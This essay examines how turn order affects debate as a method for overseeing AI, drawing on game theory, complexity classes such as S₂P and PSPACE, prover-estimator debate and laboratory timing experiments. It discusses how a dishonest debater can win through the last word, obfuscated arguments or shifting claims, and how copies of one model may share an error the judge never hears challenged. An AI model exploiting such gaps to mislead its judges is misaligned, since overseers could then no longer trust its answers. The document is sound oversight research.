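Strategy stealing is better known as an argument in favour of the first player. John Nash used it in the 1940s to show that the first player can always win the board game Hex. The first player makes any move and then plays as if they were second. This works because an extra piece on a Hex board never hurts its owner.

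### What the last word is worth

The values *L* and *H* determine which answers the debaters should give. Before the draw, each debater has an even chance of arguing last, so the final belief is equally likely to be *L* or *H*, whichever debater gave the higher answer. A debater wants an answer that is close to this belief on average. The average distance is the same for every answer from *L* to *H* and larger outside that range, so the optimal answers are exactly those from *L* to *H*, which is Kovařík and Carey's result. In the one-turn travel debate, 0.01 and 0.99 are therefore equally good answers, and the correct answer, 1, does slightly worse than either.

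Suppose Alice answers 0.9 and Bob answers 0.2. If Alice argues last, the belief ends at 0.99. Her answer is 0.09 away from that and Bob's is 0.79 away, so she scores 0.7. If Bob argues last, the belief ends at 0.01 and he scores 0.7. Kovařík and Carey prove in general (Corollary 11) that when both answers are optimal, whoever argues last scores the distance between the two answers. The debate also adopts that person's answer, so the coin toss that sets the turn order decides what the judge tells the traveller.

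Randomising who argues first makes the debate fair to Alice and Bob, since each expects to score 0 before the draw. It doesn't make the debate more accurate, because *L* and *H* don't change. A fixed order is both less fair and less accurate. Kovařík and Carey note that the last debater then does best by choosing randomly between *L* and *H* when answering, while the first debater aims, on average, for the midpoint. In the travel debate, the last debater would expect to score 0.49, half the gap, with an answer unrelated to the truth.

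The largest possible error is also at least half the gap. Every answer from *L* to *H* is optimal, so the debate may end at either *L* or *H*. The adopted answer can therefore be wrong by half the gap if the truth is exactly in the middle, and by more if the truth is anywhere else. In the travel debate the truth is at the top of the range, so the error can be as large as 0.99.

### The order effect as a warning sign

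Based on these results, Kovařík and Carey propose testing a debate by running it in both orders and comparing the scores. If the scores differ greatly, the debate is "probably far from truth-promoting". They don't regard the unfairness as much of a problem, because designers can randomise the order or make the turns simultaneous. But neither step gives the judge any missing information. In the one-turn travel debate, a large order effect is a sign that one turn isn't enough to deal with two problems.

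Adding turns helps if it lets one debater reveal everything the judge needs. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 covers the simplest case, a question whose answer depends on at most *N* features. With *N* turns each, either debater can reveal all of them whatever the other does, so the judge learns the correct answer. *L*, *H* and the truth are then equal, and arguing last gives no advantage. The travel question depends on four facts, so the proposition guarantees a correct result with four turns each, although two each are enough because Alice only needs to reveal the fixes.

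The improvement from adding turns can come all at once. Suppose 20 switches are all on, and the question is whether the number of switches that are on is odd. The judge starts out thinking that each switch is almost certainly off, so every time a debater reveals a switch, the judge becomes confident of the opposite answer. The last debater can reveal either one more switch or something irrelevant, and can therefore choose the judge's final belief. This is true whether each debater has one turn or 19. With 20 turns each, the debater who is right can reveal every switch, and the last debater no longer has an advantage.

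A small order effect is less informative, because a debate can be badly wrong in both orders. Suppose a machine passed all ten of its inspections, and the debate is about whether it did. The judge starts by giving each inspection a 50% chance of a pass. With five turns each, Alice can reveal five passes, while Bob reveals irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know the other five results, and so gives about a 3% chance that the machine passed all ten, whoever went first. Kovařík and Carey show that being even one turn short can produce the largest possible error on questions of this type.

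Turn order also has no effect when arguments count as independent evidence, because each debater uses their strongest *N* arguments and the total is the same in either order. If Bob has one strong argument and Alice has a hundred weak ones that together outweigh it, a one-turn debate favours Bob whoever goes first.

The test can also miss a real gap. The last debater's score is the distance between the two answers, so reversing the order changes nothing if both debaters give the same answer, as two copies of one model may well do. To measure the gap, a designer would have to assign them different answers.

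### Go and other games where moving first helps

Go is a zero-sum game in which the second player sees every move, yet the first player has the advantage. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, calculated the result of perfect play on small boards. Black, who moves first, wins by 25 points on a 5 × 5 board, which is the whole board. Black wins by 12 points on 4 × 7 and by 4 on 5 × 6. Black doesn't lose on any of the boards they list, though two single-row boards are draws. Nobody has proved the values for much larger boards, but the Go program KataGo estimates Black's advantage at about 9 points on 7 × 7, 10 on 8 × 8 and 7 on 9 × 9. Tournaments give White extra points to compensate.

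Black never loses under perfect play because the rules allow a player to pass. If every opening stone led to a loss, Black could pass, and White would face the same empty board, where any stone would lose. White could then do no better than pass too, which ends the game in a draw.

The proof of the max-min inequality assumes that a pair of moves has the same result in either order. Go doesn't meet this assumption, so it doesn't contradict the inequality. If both players want the centre, whoever moves first gets it. A stone also belongs to the player who placed it. White can't steal Black's plan by ignoring Black's last move, because a black stone may already occupy the point that the plan calls for. In the pixel game, by contrast, a pixel that Bob has revealed is as useful to Alice as one she revealed herself.

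Debaters can usually draw on the same material, whoever speaks first. If Alice says that the passport has expired, Bob can still talk about the passport. But some debate protocols include something that only one debater can have, most often the answer they defend.

Suppose the debaters in the holiday debate name their destinations in turn and can't name the same one. Alaska is the best choice, both debaters know it, and the debate is long enough for the judge to find out. Alice goes first and names Alaska, Bob has to defend something worse, such as Bali, and Alice wins. Hiding the order of the answers from the judge wouldn't remove this first-mover advantage, because Bob would still have to defend the worse destination and the judge would still pick the better one.

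The table shows what happens to this advantage under other rules. If the rules forbid duplicates and both debaters name the same destination at once, a coin toss decides who keeps it.

| | Debaters may give the same answer | Debaters must give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers in turn** | Alice names Alaska, Bob copies her, and they tie | Alice names Alaska and wins |
| **Simultaneous answers** | Both name Alaska and tie | Both name Alaska, and whoever wins the coin toss wins the debate |

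Either change alone removes the advantage of answering first. If the debaters answer simultaneously and can't give the same answer, one of them still gets the worse answer, but chance decides which.

Choosing a side first and arguing last are separate advantages, and a protocol can give them to different debaters. In the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, one model chose which side of a moral or political question to defend, and the other had to take the opposite side. They then repeated the debate with the other model choosing. They recognised that some positions are easier to defend, so choosing first can be valuable. It was probably less valuable here than in the Alaska example because their questions had no established correct answer. Overall, their sequential debates favoured whoever argued second.

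Allowing duplicate answers also protects a debater against the last word. In feature debate, whoever argues last scores the distance between the answers, which is zero if the answers are the same. A debater who has to argue first, but can see the opponent's answer before giving one, can copy it and lose nothing. Irving and colleagues allow duplicates for a different reason, so that nobody has to defend an answer they believe is false. But two debaters who agree have little reason to expose each other's mistakes. If both are copies of one model and share a mistaken belief, they may give the same wrong answer, and the judge will hear no argument against it.

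## Complexity theory: what debate loses when debaters cannot answer each other

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. It can therefore measure how hard a question a judge can settle with two debaters' help, and how much of that help is lost if the debaters can't read each other's arguments. Most of the results below assume that the debaters can compute anything. The judge has to work in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

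### What a reply adds

Suppose a traveller asks whether there is a plan for reaching Bali that would work under every combination of strikes, storms and cancelled flights. The judge can quickly check one plan against one combination, but there are far too many plans and combinations to check every pair.

A judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues describe what each additional statement makes possible. If Alice may offer one statement for the judge to check, the judge can also settle questions in NP, such as whether there is a plan that works when every flight runs on time. The traveller's question, whether some plan survives every combination of disruptions, needs a second statement. Alice names a plan, Bob reads it and names a combination of disruptions, and the judge checks whether the plan survives.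 If some plan survives everything, Alice names it and wins whatever Bob says. If every plan has a weakness, Bob names the weakness in hers and wins. With perfect play, therefore, whoever is right wins. Questions of this form, "is there an *x* such that the judge approves for all *y*?", make up the class Σ₂P.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all", and the resulting classes form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This kind of debate can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with room for one transcript could work through every possible debate in turn.

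Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting primes. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169, with 95 up to 500 and 74 above. Bob knows there are only 73 above 500, so he challenges that half. Alice then has to split that half again. At least one of her new figures must be false, and Bob challenges that one. After about ten challenges they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob had to choose a half before seeing Alice's figures, he could only guess, and one wrong guess would leave him disputing a true claim.

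The judge in this debate checks one number and doesn't count the rest, so the verdict is reliable only if both debaters play well. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a catalogue of such results, includes this condition in its definition. A method reaches a complexity class if the judge has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly, even if the judge couldn't confirm the answer.

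### One exchange without replies

Now suppose there are only two routes to Bali, each with a change of planes at a different airport, and a strike could close either airport but not both. The correct answer to the traveller's question is then no.

| | Bob: a strike closes Tokyo | Bob: a strike closes Doha |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: fly via Tokyo** | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| **Alice: fly via Doha** | Alice wins | Bob wins |

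Bob always wins if he reads Alice's plan first, but only half the time if they write simultaneously, because they are then playing matching pennies. The judge could fix this by letting Bob list both strikes. But a journey with 50 legs and two options per leg has about a quadrillion versions, and Bob can't list a strike for every version if each has a different weakness.

The class S₂P contains the questions that a judge can settle with one simultaneous exchange. Ran Canetti defined it in the 1990s, as did Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, independently. A question belongs to S₂P if the judge has a polynomial-time test with two properties:

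- If the answer is yes, Alice has a statement that wins whatever Bob writes.
- If the answer is no, Bob has a statement that wins whatever Alice writes.

Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, calls these statements irrefutable proofs. Bob may need a different reply to each of Alice's statements in Σ₂P, but in S₂P he needs a single statement that defeats all of hers.

Every question in S₂P is also in Σ₂P, where Alice speaks first, and in Π₂P, the class of "for all *y*, is there an *x*?" questions, where Bob speaks first. This is because an irrefutable statement wins in either order. Cai notes that S₂P consists of exactly the questions that a single test settles correctly in both orders. With that test and perfect play, neither debater gains from speaking last, so the max-min equals the min-max.

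It doesn't matter whether the judge assigns the sides. In Canetti's version, both debaters try to establish the right answer. Cai shows that this version is equivalent to the one with assigned sides by having each debater also state an answer. The judge accepts the answer if the debaters agree and applies the original test if they disagree.

### How much one exchange can settle

An NP solver is a device that determines whether a puzzle with easily checked solutions has one. Russell and Sundaram showed that S₂P contains every question that a computer with an NP solver can answer in polynomial time. Cai proved that every question in S₂P is also in ZPP^NP, the class of questions such a computer can answer in polynomial time on average if it can also toss coins but must never give a wrong answer. Two debaters with unlimited computing power who each write one statement without seeing the other's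 are therefore about as useful to the judge as an NP solver.

Cai's proof uses the solver to act out the exchange:

1. Start a list of possible statements by Alice, with any statement on it.
2. Ask the solver for a statement by Bob that beats everything on the list. If there isn't one, Bob has no irrefutable statement, so the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, use the solver to draw a random sample of Bob's statements that beat the list, and ask for a statement by Alice that beats the whole sample. If there isn't one, the answer is no.
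4. Otherwise, add her statement to the list and return to step 2. With high probability, the new statement beats at least half of Bob's remaining candidates.

Because the number of candidates keeps halving, the computer soon has few enough to check individually. It can reach a verdict without finding the irrefutable statement. Fortnow (2025) showed in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P* that finding the statement is probably harder than reaching the verdict. If it weren't, Cai's result would extend to every question in both Σ₂P and Π₂P.

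If S₂P equalled Σ₂P, a single simultaneous exchange could replace any debate with a fixed number of turns, not just a claim and a reply. Swapping Alice's and Bob's roles turns a yes into a no, so S₂P would also equal Π₂P, and the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into it. Complexity theorists generally expect that S₂P and Σ₂P differ, but they haven't proved it. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, all these classes would equal P.

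### Random choices and prepared replies

Perhaps the debaters could choose their statements at random, and the judge could watch many debates and see how often each side wins. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games of this kind. Each player has an enormous number of moves and chooses one without seeing the other's, but a small circuit can compute the result of any pair of moves. The value of the game is the average result when both sides randomise as well as possible. How hard this value is to find depends on the precision required.

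| Precision | Difficulty of finding the value |
|---|---|
| Exact | As hard as any question in EXP, the class of questions solvable in exponential time |
| Within a fixed margin, such as 0.1 | As hard as S₂P, in a version where the judge need not be right about borderline cases |
| Within a fixed percentage of the value itself | At least as hard as Π₂P, and no harder than PSPACE |

A judge who watches a reasonable number of debates can only estimate the value within a fixed margin, so randomising does not let the judge decide any problem outside S₂P. This is because a short list of statements can approximate a random strategy. Suppose each side has 2¹⁰⁰ possible statements and every exchange ends in a win or a loss. By a theorem that Fortnow and colleagues use, each debater has a list of about 3,500 statements that performs within 0.1 of the best random strategy. The debaters can submit their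 lists simultaneously, and the judge can average the results of all the pairings.

The last row of the table shows why randomising doesn't help Bob in the travel debate. His chance of winning is zero if some plan survives everything; otherwise it is above zero, but may be as low as one in a quadrillion. A judge who could tell these chances apart would know whether such a plan exists, but no practical number of debates would reveal the difference. Fortnow and colleagues prove that distinguishing chances this close is strictly harder than distinguishing chances separated by a fixed margin, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

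A debater can also make up for a missing reply by preparing it in advance. Cai recounts Samik Sengupta's observation about questions of the form "does every challenge have an answer?" Alice submits a circuit that produces answers, Bob submits a challenge, and the judge runs the circuit on it. If the circuit can handle every challenge, Alice doesn't need to see Bob's. If small circuits could solve every NP problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S₂P. A simultaneous exchange therefore loses only the replies that are too complicated to write down beforehand as a general method. A debater can often prepare for a few obvious objections, but probably not for everything a strong opponent might say.

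### Several simultaneous rounds

Simultaneous debaters can reply to each other if there is more than one round. In the travel debate, two rounds are enough. The judge uses Alice's plan from the first round and ignores what Bob wrote. Bob then reads the plan, and in the second round the judge uses his disruption and ignores what Alice wrote. The result is the same as in a sequential debate.

This works for a debate of any length. A sequential debate with *n* statements can be run as a simultaneous debate with *n* rounds if the judge ignores, in each round, the debater who would not have spoken in the sequential version. The debaters can read the ignored statements but have no reason to respond to them. The amount of writing at most doubles, so polynomially many simultaneous rounds are enough to decide every problem in PSPACE.

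Real protocols don't have to waste half the text. In 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics problems and worried about both first-mover and last-mover advantages. They settled on the following structure:

1. Both debaters simultaneously give an answer and the subclaims that support it.
2. After reading each other's claims, both simultaneously write objections.
3. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round.
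4. When the dispute is small enough, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides it.

In the prime-counting debate, Alice's figures of 95 and 74 would appear at the same time as Bob's 95 and 73, and Bob would then object to the 74. Neither debater moves first within a step, but every objection comes after the claim it attacks.

The team also found a use for hiding part of the debate from a debater. Suppose Alice says that there are three primes between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). She has counted 5 twice, but whichever claim Bob attacks, she can choose a meaning of "between" that makes it true. The team let Bob, who still sees everything Alice says, question a copy of Alice that hasn't seen his challenge. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which claim needs defending, and if Alice later contradicts it, Bob can show the judge. In theory,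 this cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

### Which part of the sequence matters

These results depend on Bob reading Alice's claim before he chooses which part to challenge, and on Alice reading his challenge before she defends that part. They hold whether or not the other debater is also writing at each step.

The judge doesn't need to know when each debater wrote, either. In the travel debate, the judge only has to check Alice's plan against Bob's disruption. In a longer debate, the judge has to know which claim a challenge refers to, but the debater making the challenge can name the claim.

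Irving and colleagues' pixel game suggests that it also matters whether Alice has to stick to her claim. In one version, the dishonest program had to name a false digit at the start; in another, it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could switch from one wrong digit to another during the game. The table shows how often the honest program won when the judge saw four pixels.

| | Honest program moves first | Honest program moves second |
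|---|---|---|
| **Liar can change its story** | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| **Liar must name a digit first** | 83.8% | 86.7% |

Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest program more than moving second did. It also reduced the difference between moving first and second from about 17 percentage points to 3. The judge couldn't see the order in either version, so hiding it can't explain the improvement.

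### Prover-estimator debate

Reading a claim doesn't help Bob if he can't find what is wrong with it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims must be false. But to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no published method can do that in a practical amount of time if the number is large enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

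The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader objected that no physical machine could play optimally if PSPACE problems are as hard as theorists believe, so guarantees about optimal play may not apply to the models people can build.

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob, the estimator, an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw, only to be realistic about where it might be. The debate works as follows:

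1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob reads them and gives a probability to every combination of true and false.
4. Alice reads his probabilities and picks one subclaim to contest. She says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, until it is small enough for human judgement to settle.

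At each level, the scoring compares the probability Bob gave the contested claim with the one his new, more detailed estimates imply. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite. At the end, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier.

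Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that they can't all be true. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she will probably contest a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim the same way, he will probably be off by only about 1 point. So she can expect to gain very little, even though Bob never found the factor.

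Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument with ten essential steps, by doubting each step a little. The protocol therefore guarantees that Alice can win honestly only when her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. For ten essential steps, *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most studies found a drug effective, when two-thirds of them did, however many studies there are. If Alice knows only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

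### Committing first and speaking first

The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can give a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims, she has an honest strategy that does well against every possible Bob.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low unless she usually answers correctly, and who doesn't need much more computation than she does.

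The second part allows a different Bob for each Alice, much as Bob needed a different disruption for each travel plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him from her strategy. They start with a Bob who gives every combination equal probability. They then look for a way this Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, adjust the estimates to remove that difference, and repeat until she can no longer tell. The finished Bob uses Alice's strategy in his calculations, so they can't construct him until her strategy is fixed. A different Alice might notice errors in his estimates that this one missed.

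The result is therefore about a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads and Bob follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if stable arguments are almost always available and Alice can answer their subclaims, she answers nearly every question correctly in any such equilibrium. Constructing Bob requires the true answers, so nobody can do it in practice. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him.

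Alice commits first to a whole strategy, in practice a trained model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response. Within a debate, the two take turns, and Alice chooses what to contest after reading Bob's estimates. Committing first gives Bob the chance to adapt to her, rather than giving her the kind of advantage she got from buying the first ticket in the concert game.

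The order of messages matters for a separate reason. Bob has to read the subclaims before giving his estimates, or he wouldn't know what he was estimating. Alice has to see those estimates before choosing a subclaim, because her honest strategy relies on looking for his largest error.

The human judge settles only the last small claim, and can do so without knowing who spoke first. The scoring rule must match each of Bob's estimates to the right round, but a computer can apply it. A designer could therefore hide the order from the human judge without affecting either part of the theorem, as long as Alice and Bob can still read each other's messages.

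## Laboratory games: people respond to order even when they cannot see the move

Game theory treats an unseen first move like a simultaneous one, provided both players know it is unseen. In *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, Rapoport (1997) traces this to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who distinguished when a move is made from whether a later player knows about it, and used only the second to define a game. In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether people might play two games differently even if both reduce to the same table of plans and payoffs. Experimenters have since found several such pairs, though the differences are often small and at least one may come from the experimental procedure.

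### Coordination games

The usual test is the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Both know who chooses first, but the second player cannot see the first player's choice. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) ran this test in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, though they mainly studied what happens when one player can take a certain payoff instead of playing, so that choosing to play may signal what that player intends. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) describe the hidden-move result in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*. When both players chose simultaneously, play settled near the mixed equilibrium, in which the two often fail to coordinate. When one player chose first but the other could not see the choice, pairs tended to coordinate on the first mover's preferred outcome.

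Rapoport tried a version with three players, since the order might be too obvious a hint with only two. In groups of three, 36 students at Baylor University each picked *a*, *b* or *c*. If all three picked the same letter, one player got $10, another $6 and the third $2, and a different player got the $10 for each letter. If their picks didn't all match, nobody got anything. The computer announced an order of play, kept the choices hidden until everyone had chosen, and reshuffled the groups and roles after every round.

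If the order made no difference, the first mover's favourite letter would get a third of the choices. It got 61% in one block of ten rounds and 64% in another. First movers chose it 66% of the time and last movers 59%, so last movers gave way almost as often as first movers took advantage. But people differed a lot. Fourteen of the 36 players chose the first mover's favourite in at least 17 of their 20 rounds, while a few ignored the order and stuck to one letter.

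Muller and Sadanand ran 1,800 one-shot games with 120 people. They used the battle of the sexes, with and without an alternative payoff like Cooper's, and a game with three strategies. When people knew the order but couldn't see the first move, their choices shifted towards those people made when they could see it. This effect was weaker in the more complicated games. The way the games were presented also had a strong effect. Some participants saw a payoff table and others a tree, in which one player's options branch off from the other's. The tree seemed to make people think in sequence even when they were choosing simultaneously.

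### Sharing a pool and paying for a public good

In another of Rapoport's experiments, 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each asked for some units from a common pool. If the requests totaled no more than the pool, everyone got what they asked for; otherwise, they all got nothing. Going first is an advantage if the others can see the request, because a large request forces them to ask for less. The table compares average requests with those from an earlier study that used the same procedure but showed people the requests made before theirs.

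| Place in the order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier requests hidden** | 139 | 122 | 116 | 103 | 102 |
| **Earlier requests visible** | 172 | 135 | 125 | 104 | 102 |

Hiding the requests made the decline from earlier to later players less steep but didn't eliminate it. Rapoport also asked people to guess what the others had requested. Their guesses suggest that they expected players near the front to ask for more, but didn't expect those who moved after they did to ask for less. Rapoport concluded that people were thinking about what had already happened rather than working backwards from the end of the game. The decline was statistically significant only when the size of the pool was uncertain. When everyone knew that it held 500 units, players may have settled on the obvious even split of 100 each.

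The third experiment was a public-good game. Seventy students at the Technion in Haifa played in groups of up to seven, and each put a card in a blue box or a red one. Each player who chose blue earned 6 shekels, but everyone lost 12 if more than three cards went into the blue box. If people can see the earlier cards, the first three should choose blue and leave the last four to choose red to prevent the loss. When opaque boxes hid the earlier cards, people in the first three places chose red 19% of the time, and people in the last three places chose it 39% of the time.

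Each student played these games from both an early and a late position, so Rapoport could check who responded to the order. In 140 such comparisons, the student made the same choice from both positions 92 times, switched in the predicted direction 39 times and in the opposite direction 9 times. The average effect therefore came from a minority who responded strongly.

### The dispute over the weak-link game

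In all these games, the first mover wants something different from the others. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) looked for a timing effect in the weak-link game, where all the players prefer the same outcome. Three people each choose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own. If all three choose 7, each gets 1.3, and if all choose 1, each gets 0.7. Everyone prefers the outcome with three 7s, but choosing 7 is risky because a player who does so gets only 0.1 if someone else chooses 1.

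Average effort was about one level higher when people chose in a known order, without seeing each other's choices, than when they chose simultaneously. In the other game, ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it. The order slightly changed the smallest offer that responders would accept and hardly changed the offers themselves. Weber and colleagues concluded that timing affects behaviour in both games, "but not substantially".

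Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, objected that the weak-link groups had stayed together for several rounds, with the same person always going first and everyone seeing the results, so a first mover who chose 7 in one round showed the others what to expect in the next. Li repeated the experiment in Shanghai with fixed groups and found the same one-level difference. The difference was as large when players had the labels "first", "second" and "last" but chose simultaneously.

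Li then reshuffled the groups after every round, and average effort in the version with a known order fell from 3.3 to about 1.2. But Li didn't report a simultaneous version with reshuffled groups, and strangers may do worse at this game in any order. A simpler two-person game, in which players changed partners every round, gives a fairer comparison. Players chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid only if both chose it. They chose the risky option 21% of the time with a known order and 23% when choosing simultaneously. Rates in individual sessions ranged from 8% to 41%, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

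Li's objection is weaker against Rapoport's coordination game, which changed groups and roles every round, and against Muller and Sadanand's one-shot games. The effect is therefore fairly secure when people disagree about which outcome is best and the order suggests whose favourite to choose, but doubtful when they already agree.

### Games with one equilibrium

Researchers can also test the effect with games in which players don't have to choose between equilibria. Güth, Huck and Rapoport looked for the limits of the effect in 1998 and, according to Capra and colleagues, found no timing effect in games that players can solve by ruling out inferior options.

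Poulsen and Roos's experiment in Copenhagen also found no lasting effect. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points, and the second could decide whether to look at the first player's demand. The second player made this decision before the first player's demand in one treatment (44 people) and after it in another (64 people). The first player never learned of the decision before making a demand, so only its timing differed.

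On average, 18.2% of second players declined to look when they decided early and 11.2% when they decided late. Most of the gap came from the early rounds, and over all 15 rounds it was not statistically significant. This was a demanding test, because players who secretly refuse to look can never gain by it and will sometimes lose. The test also left the order of the demands unchanged, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect in the battle of the sexes.

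Telling the first player whether the second would look had a much larger effect than the timing of an unseen decision. With this information given to first players, the share of second players who refused to look rose from under 40% at the start to more than 85% by the end. After a refusal, first players demanded exactly half the points 90% of the time. When they knew the second player would look, they demanded 63 points on average.

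Capra and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025, using games that each have a single equilibrium. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical damaged antiques, from 4 to 8 units in steps of one half. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, plus 1 for the lower claimant and minus 1 for the higher. Each traveller earns the most by claiming just less than the other, and this reasoning leads down to 4. The 108 participants played once simultaneously and once in a known order, with the second player unable to see the first player's claim.

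| | Average claim | Share who claimed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First movers** | 5.57 | 37% |
| **Second movers** | 6.14 | 15% |
| **Simultaneous players** | 5.94 | 26% |

First movers claimed 0.27 less, on average, than the same people did in the simultaneous game. Second movers' claims barely changed. The difference between first and second movers was statistically significant, though not by much (*p* = 0.039). Everyone played each version only once and without feedback, so the effect might fade with practice, as the smaller effect in Copenhagen did.

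The same people also played a version of the Trust Game, in which an investor decides how much to pass to a trustee and the trustee decides how much to return. Neither saw the other's choice. Investors passed an average of 1.94 units when they went first and 1.98 when they went second. Trustees returned 5.37 when they went first and 5.52 when they went second. Neither difference was significant. Capra and colleagues suspect that ideas about trust and fairness outweighed any effect of timing.

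### Why order might matter

One explanation is that the order of play is a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that people choose because each expects the others to notice it. Alice and Bob can choose between Bach and Stravinsky by the rule "whoever bought first gets their way". This explanation fits the battle of the sexes, Rapoport's three-player version of it, and a later experiment by Huck and Müller, which Capra and colleagues describe. In that experiment, one player began by making a choice that had no effect on the payoffs, and pairs were then more likely to settle on that player's favourite outcome. The explanation fits the common pool less well, as Rapoport points out, because the simultaneous game has only one symmetric equilibrium and so gives players less to choose between.

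Virtual observability is the idea that people who know somebody has already moved act as if they could see the move. Weber and colleagues turned it into a rule for predicting play:

1. Pretend that the earlier moves are visible, and solve the game by backward induction.
2. If the solution is also an equilibrium of the real game, with its hidden moves, expect people to play it.
3. Otherwise, expect timing to make no difference.

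The rule predicts that Alice and Bob will go to Bach if Alice buys first, and that everyone will choose 7 in the weak-link game, where the first mover's preference can't break a tie because everyone shares it. In a working paper with the same title, Weber, Camerer and Knez (1996) therefore took their results as support for virtual observability over the idea that order only helps people choose an equilibrium, but Li's experiments weaken that support.

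The results from Rapoport's pool also conflict with the rule. Suppose the pool is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1,000 units. If requests were visible, the first player should ask for 500, the second for 250, the third for 125, and so on, each asking for half of what remains. When requests are hidden, these amounts aren't an equilibrium, because the first player could expect to earn more by asking for about 266. The rule therefore predicts no timing effect. Yet the average request fell from 182 for the first player to 121 for the last, the clearest decline in the experiment.

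Capra and colleagues define a looser version, general virtual observability, which drops the requirement that the solution be an equilibrium of the real game. The first mover acts as if the next player will see the move and respond to it. This could explain the falling requests, but it predicts the opposite of what happened in the Traveler's Dilemma. A first mover who expects to pay the penalty whatever they claim should claim 8, but first movers claimed less than everyone else. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first may make people think more carefully about strategy.

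Hammond's cheap-talk account explains the first mover's advantage without supposing that anyone imagines seeing a hidden move. He considers what Alice would tell Bob if they could talk after she bought her ticket. Only her message matters, because nothing Bob says can change a ticket she already has. Hammond assumes that Bob will follow any recommendation that is an equilibrium of the game without talking, so Alice recommends the equilibrium she likes best.

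The account fits the battle of the sexes and extends naturally to Rapoport's coordination game. It can't explain why order affected claims in the Traveler's Dilemma, where Alice has only one equilibrium to recommend. Güth, Huck and Rapoport let players send messages in one of their experiments, but Hammond criticises the phrase "B learns about A's decision" in the instructions. Participants may not have realised that a message could be false.

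### Hiding a move and hiding who moved first

These experiments show that an experimenter can hide a move without hiding the order, and that people may respond to the order alone. An experimenter can also hide the order while showing some of the moves. *Position uncertainty in a sequential public goods game* (2024) tests a theory in which people contribute in turn and see some earlier contributions, but don't know their own place in the sequence. In theory everybody contributes, because anyone might be followed by people they could encourage to contribute. That motive would disappear if nobody could see earlier contributions.

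| | Players know the order | Players don't know the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Later players see earlier moves** | An ordinary sequential game | The public goods game with unknown places |
| **Later players don't see earlier moves** | Rapoport's three experiments | Simultaneous choice, with no mention of an order |

If a debate designer leaves Alice's argument out of Bob's prompt but still calls him "the second debater", Bob knows the order without seeing her move, like Rapoport's participants. Names such as "the debater for Bali" would avoid this. The labels in Li's experiment and the game trees in Muller and Sadanand's suggest that even small cues can make people think of the moves as sequential.

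Order changed the outcome in these experiments because the players knew the order and chose differently as a result. Hiding the order from a judge wouldn't remove this kind of effect. The experiments had no judge, only fixed rules that turned the players' choices into payoffs, so they didn't test how a judge responds to order.

### From coordination to debate

The strongest results come from games in which Bob gains by going along with Alice. He doesn't gain by doing so in a zero-sum debate, so the 61% and 64% in Rapoport's coordination game are weak evidence of how often an opening debater would win.

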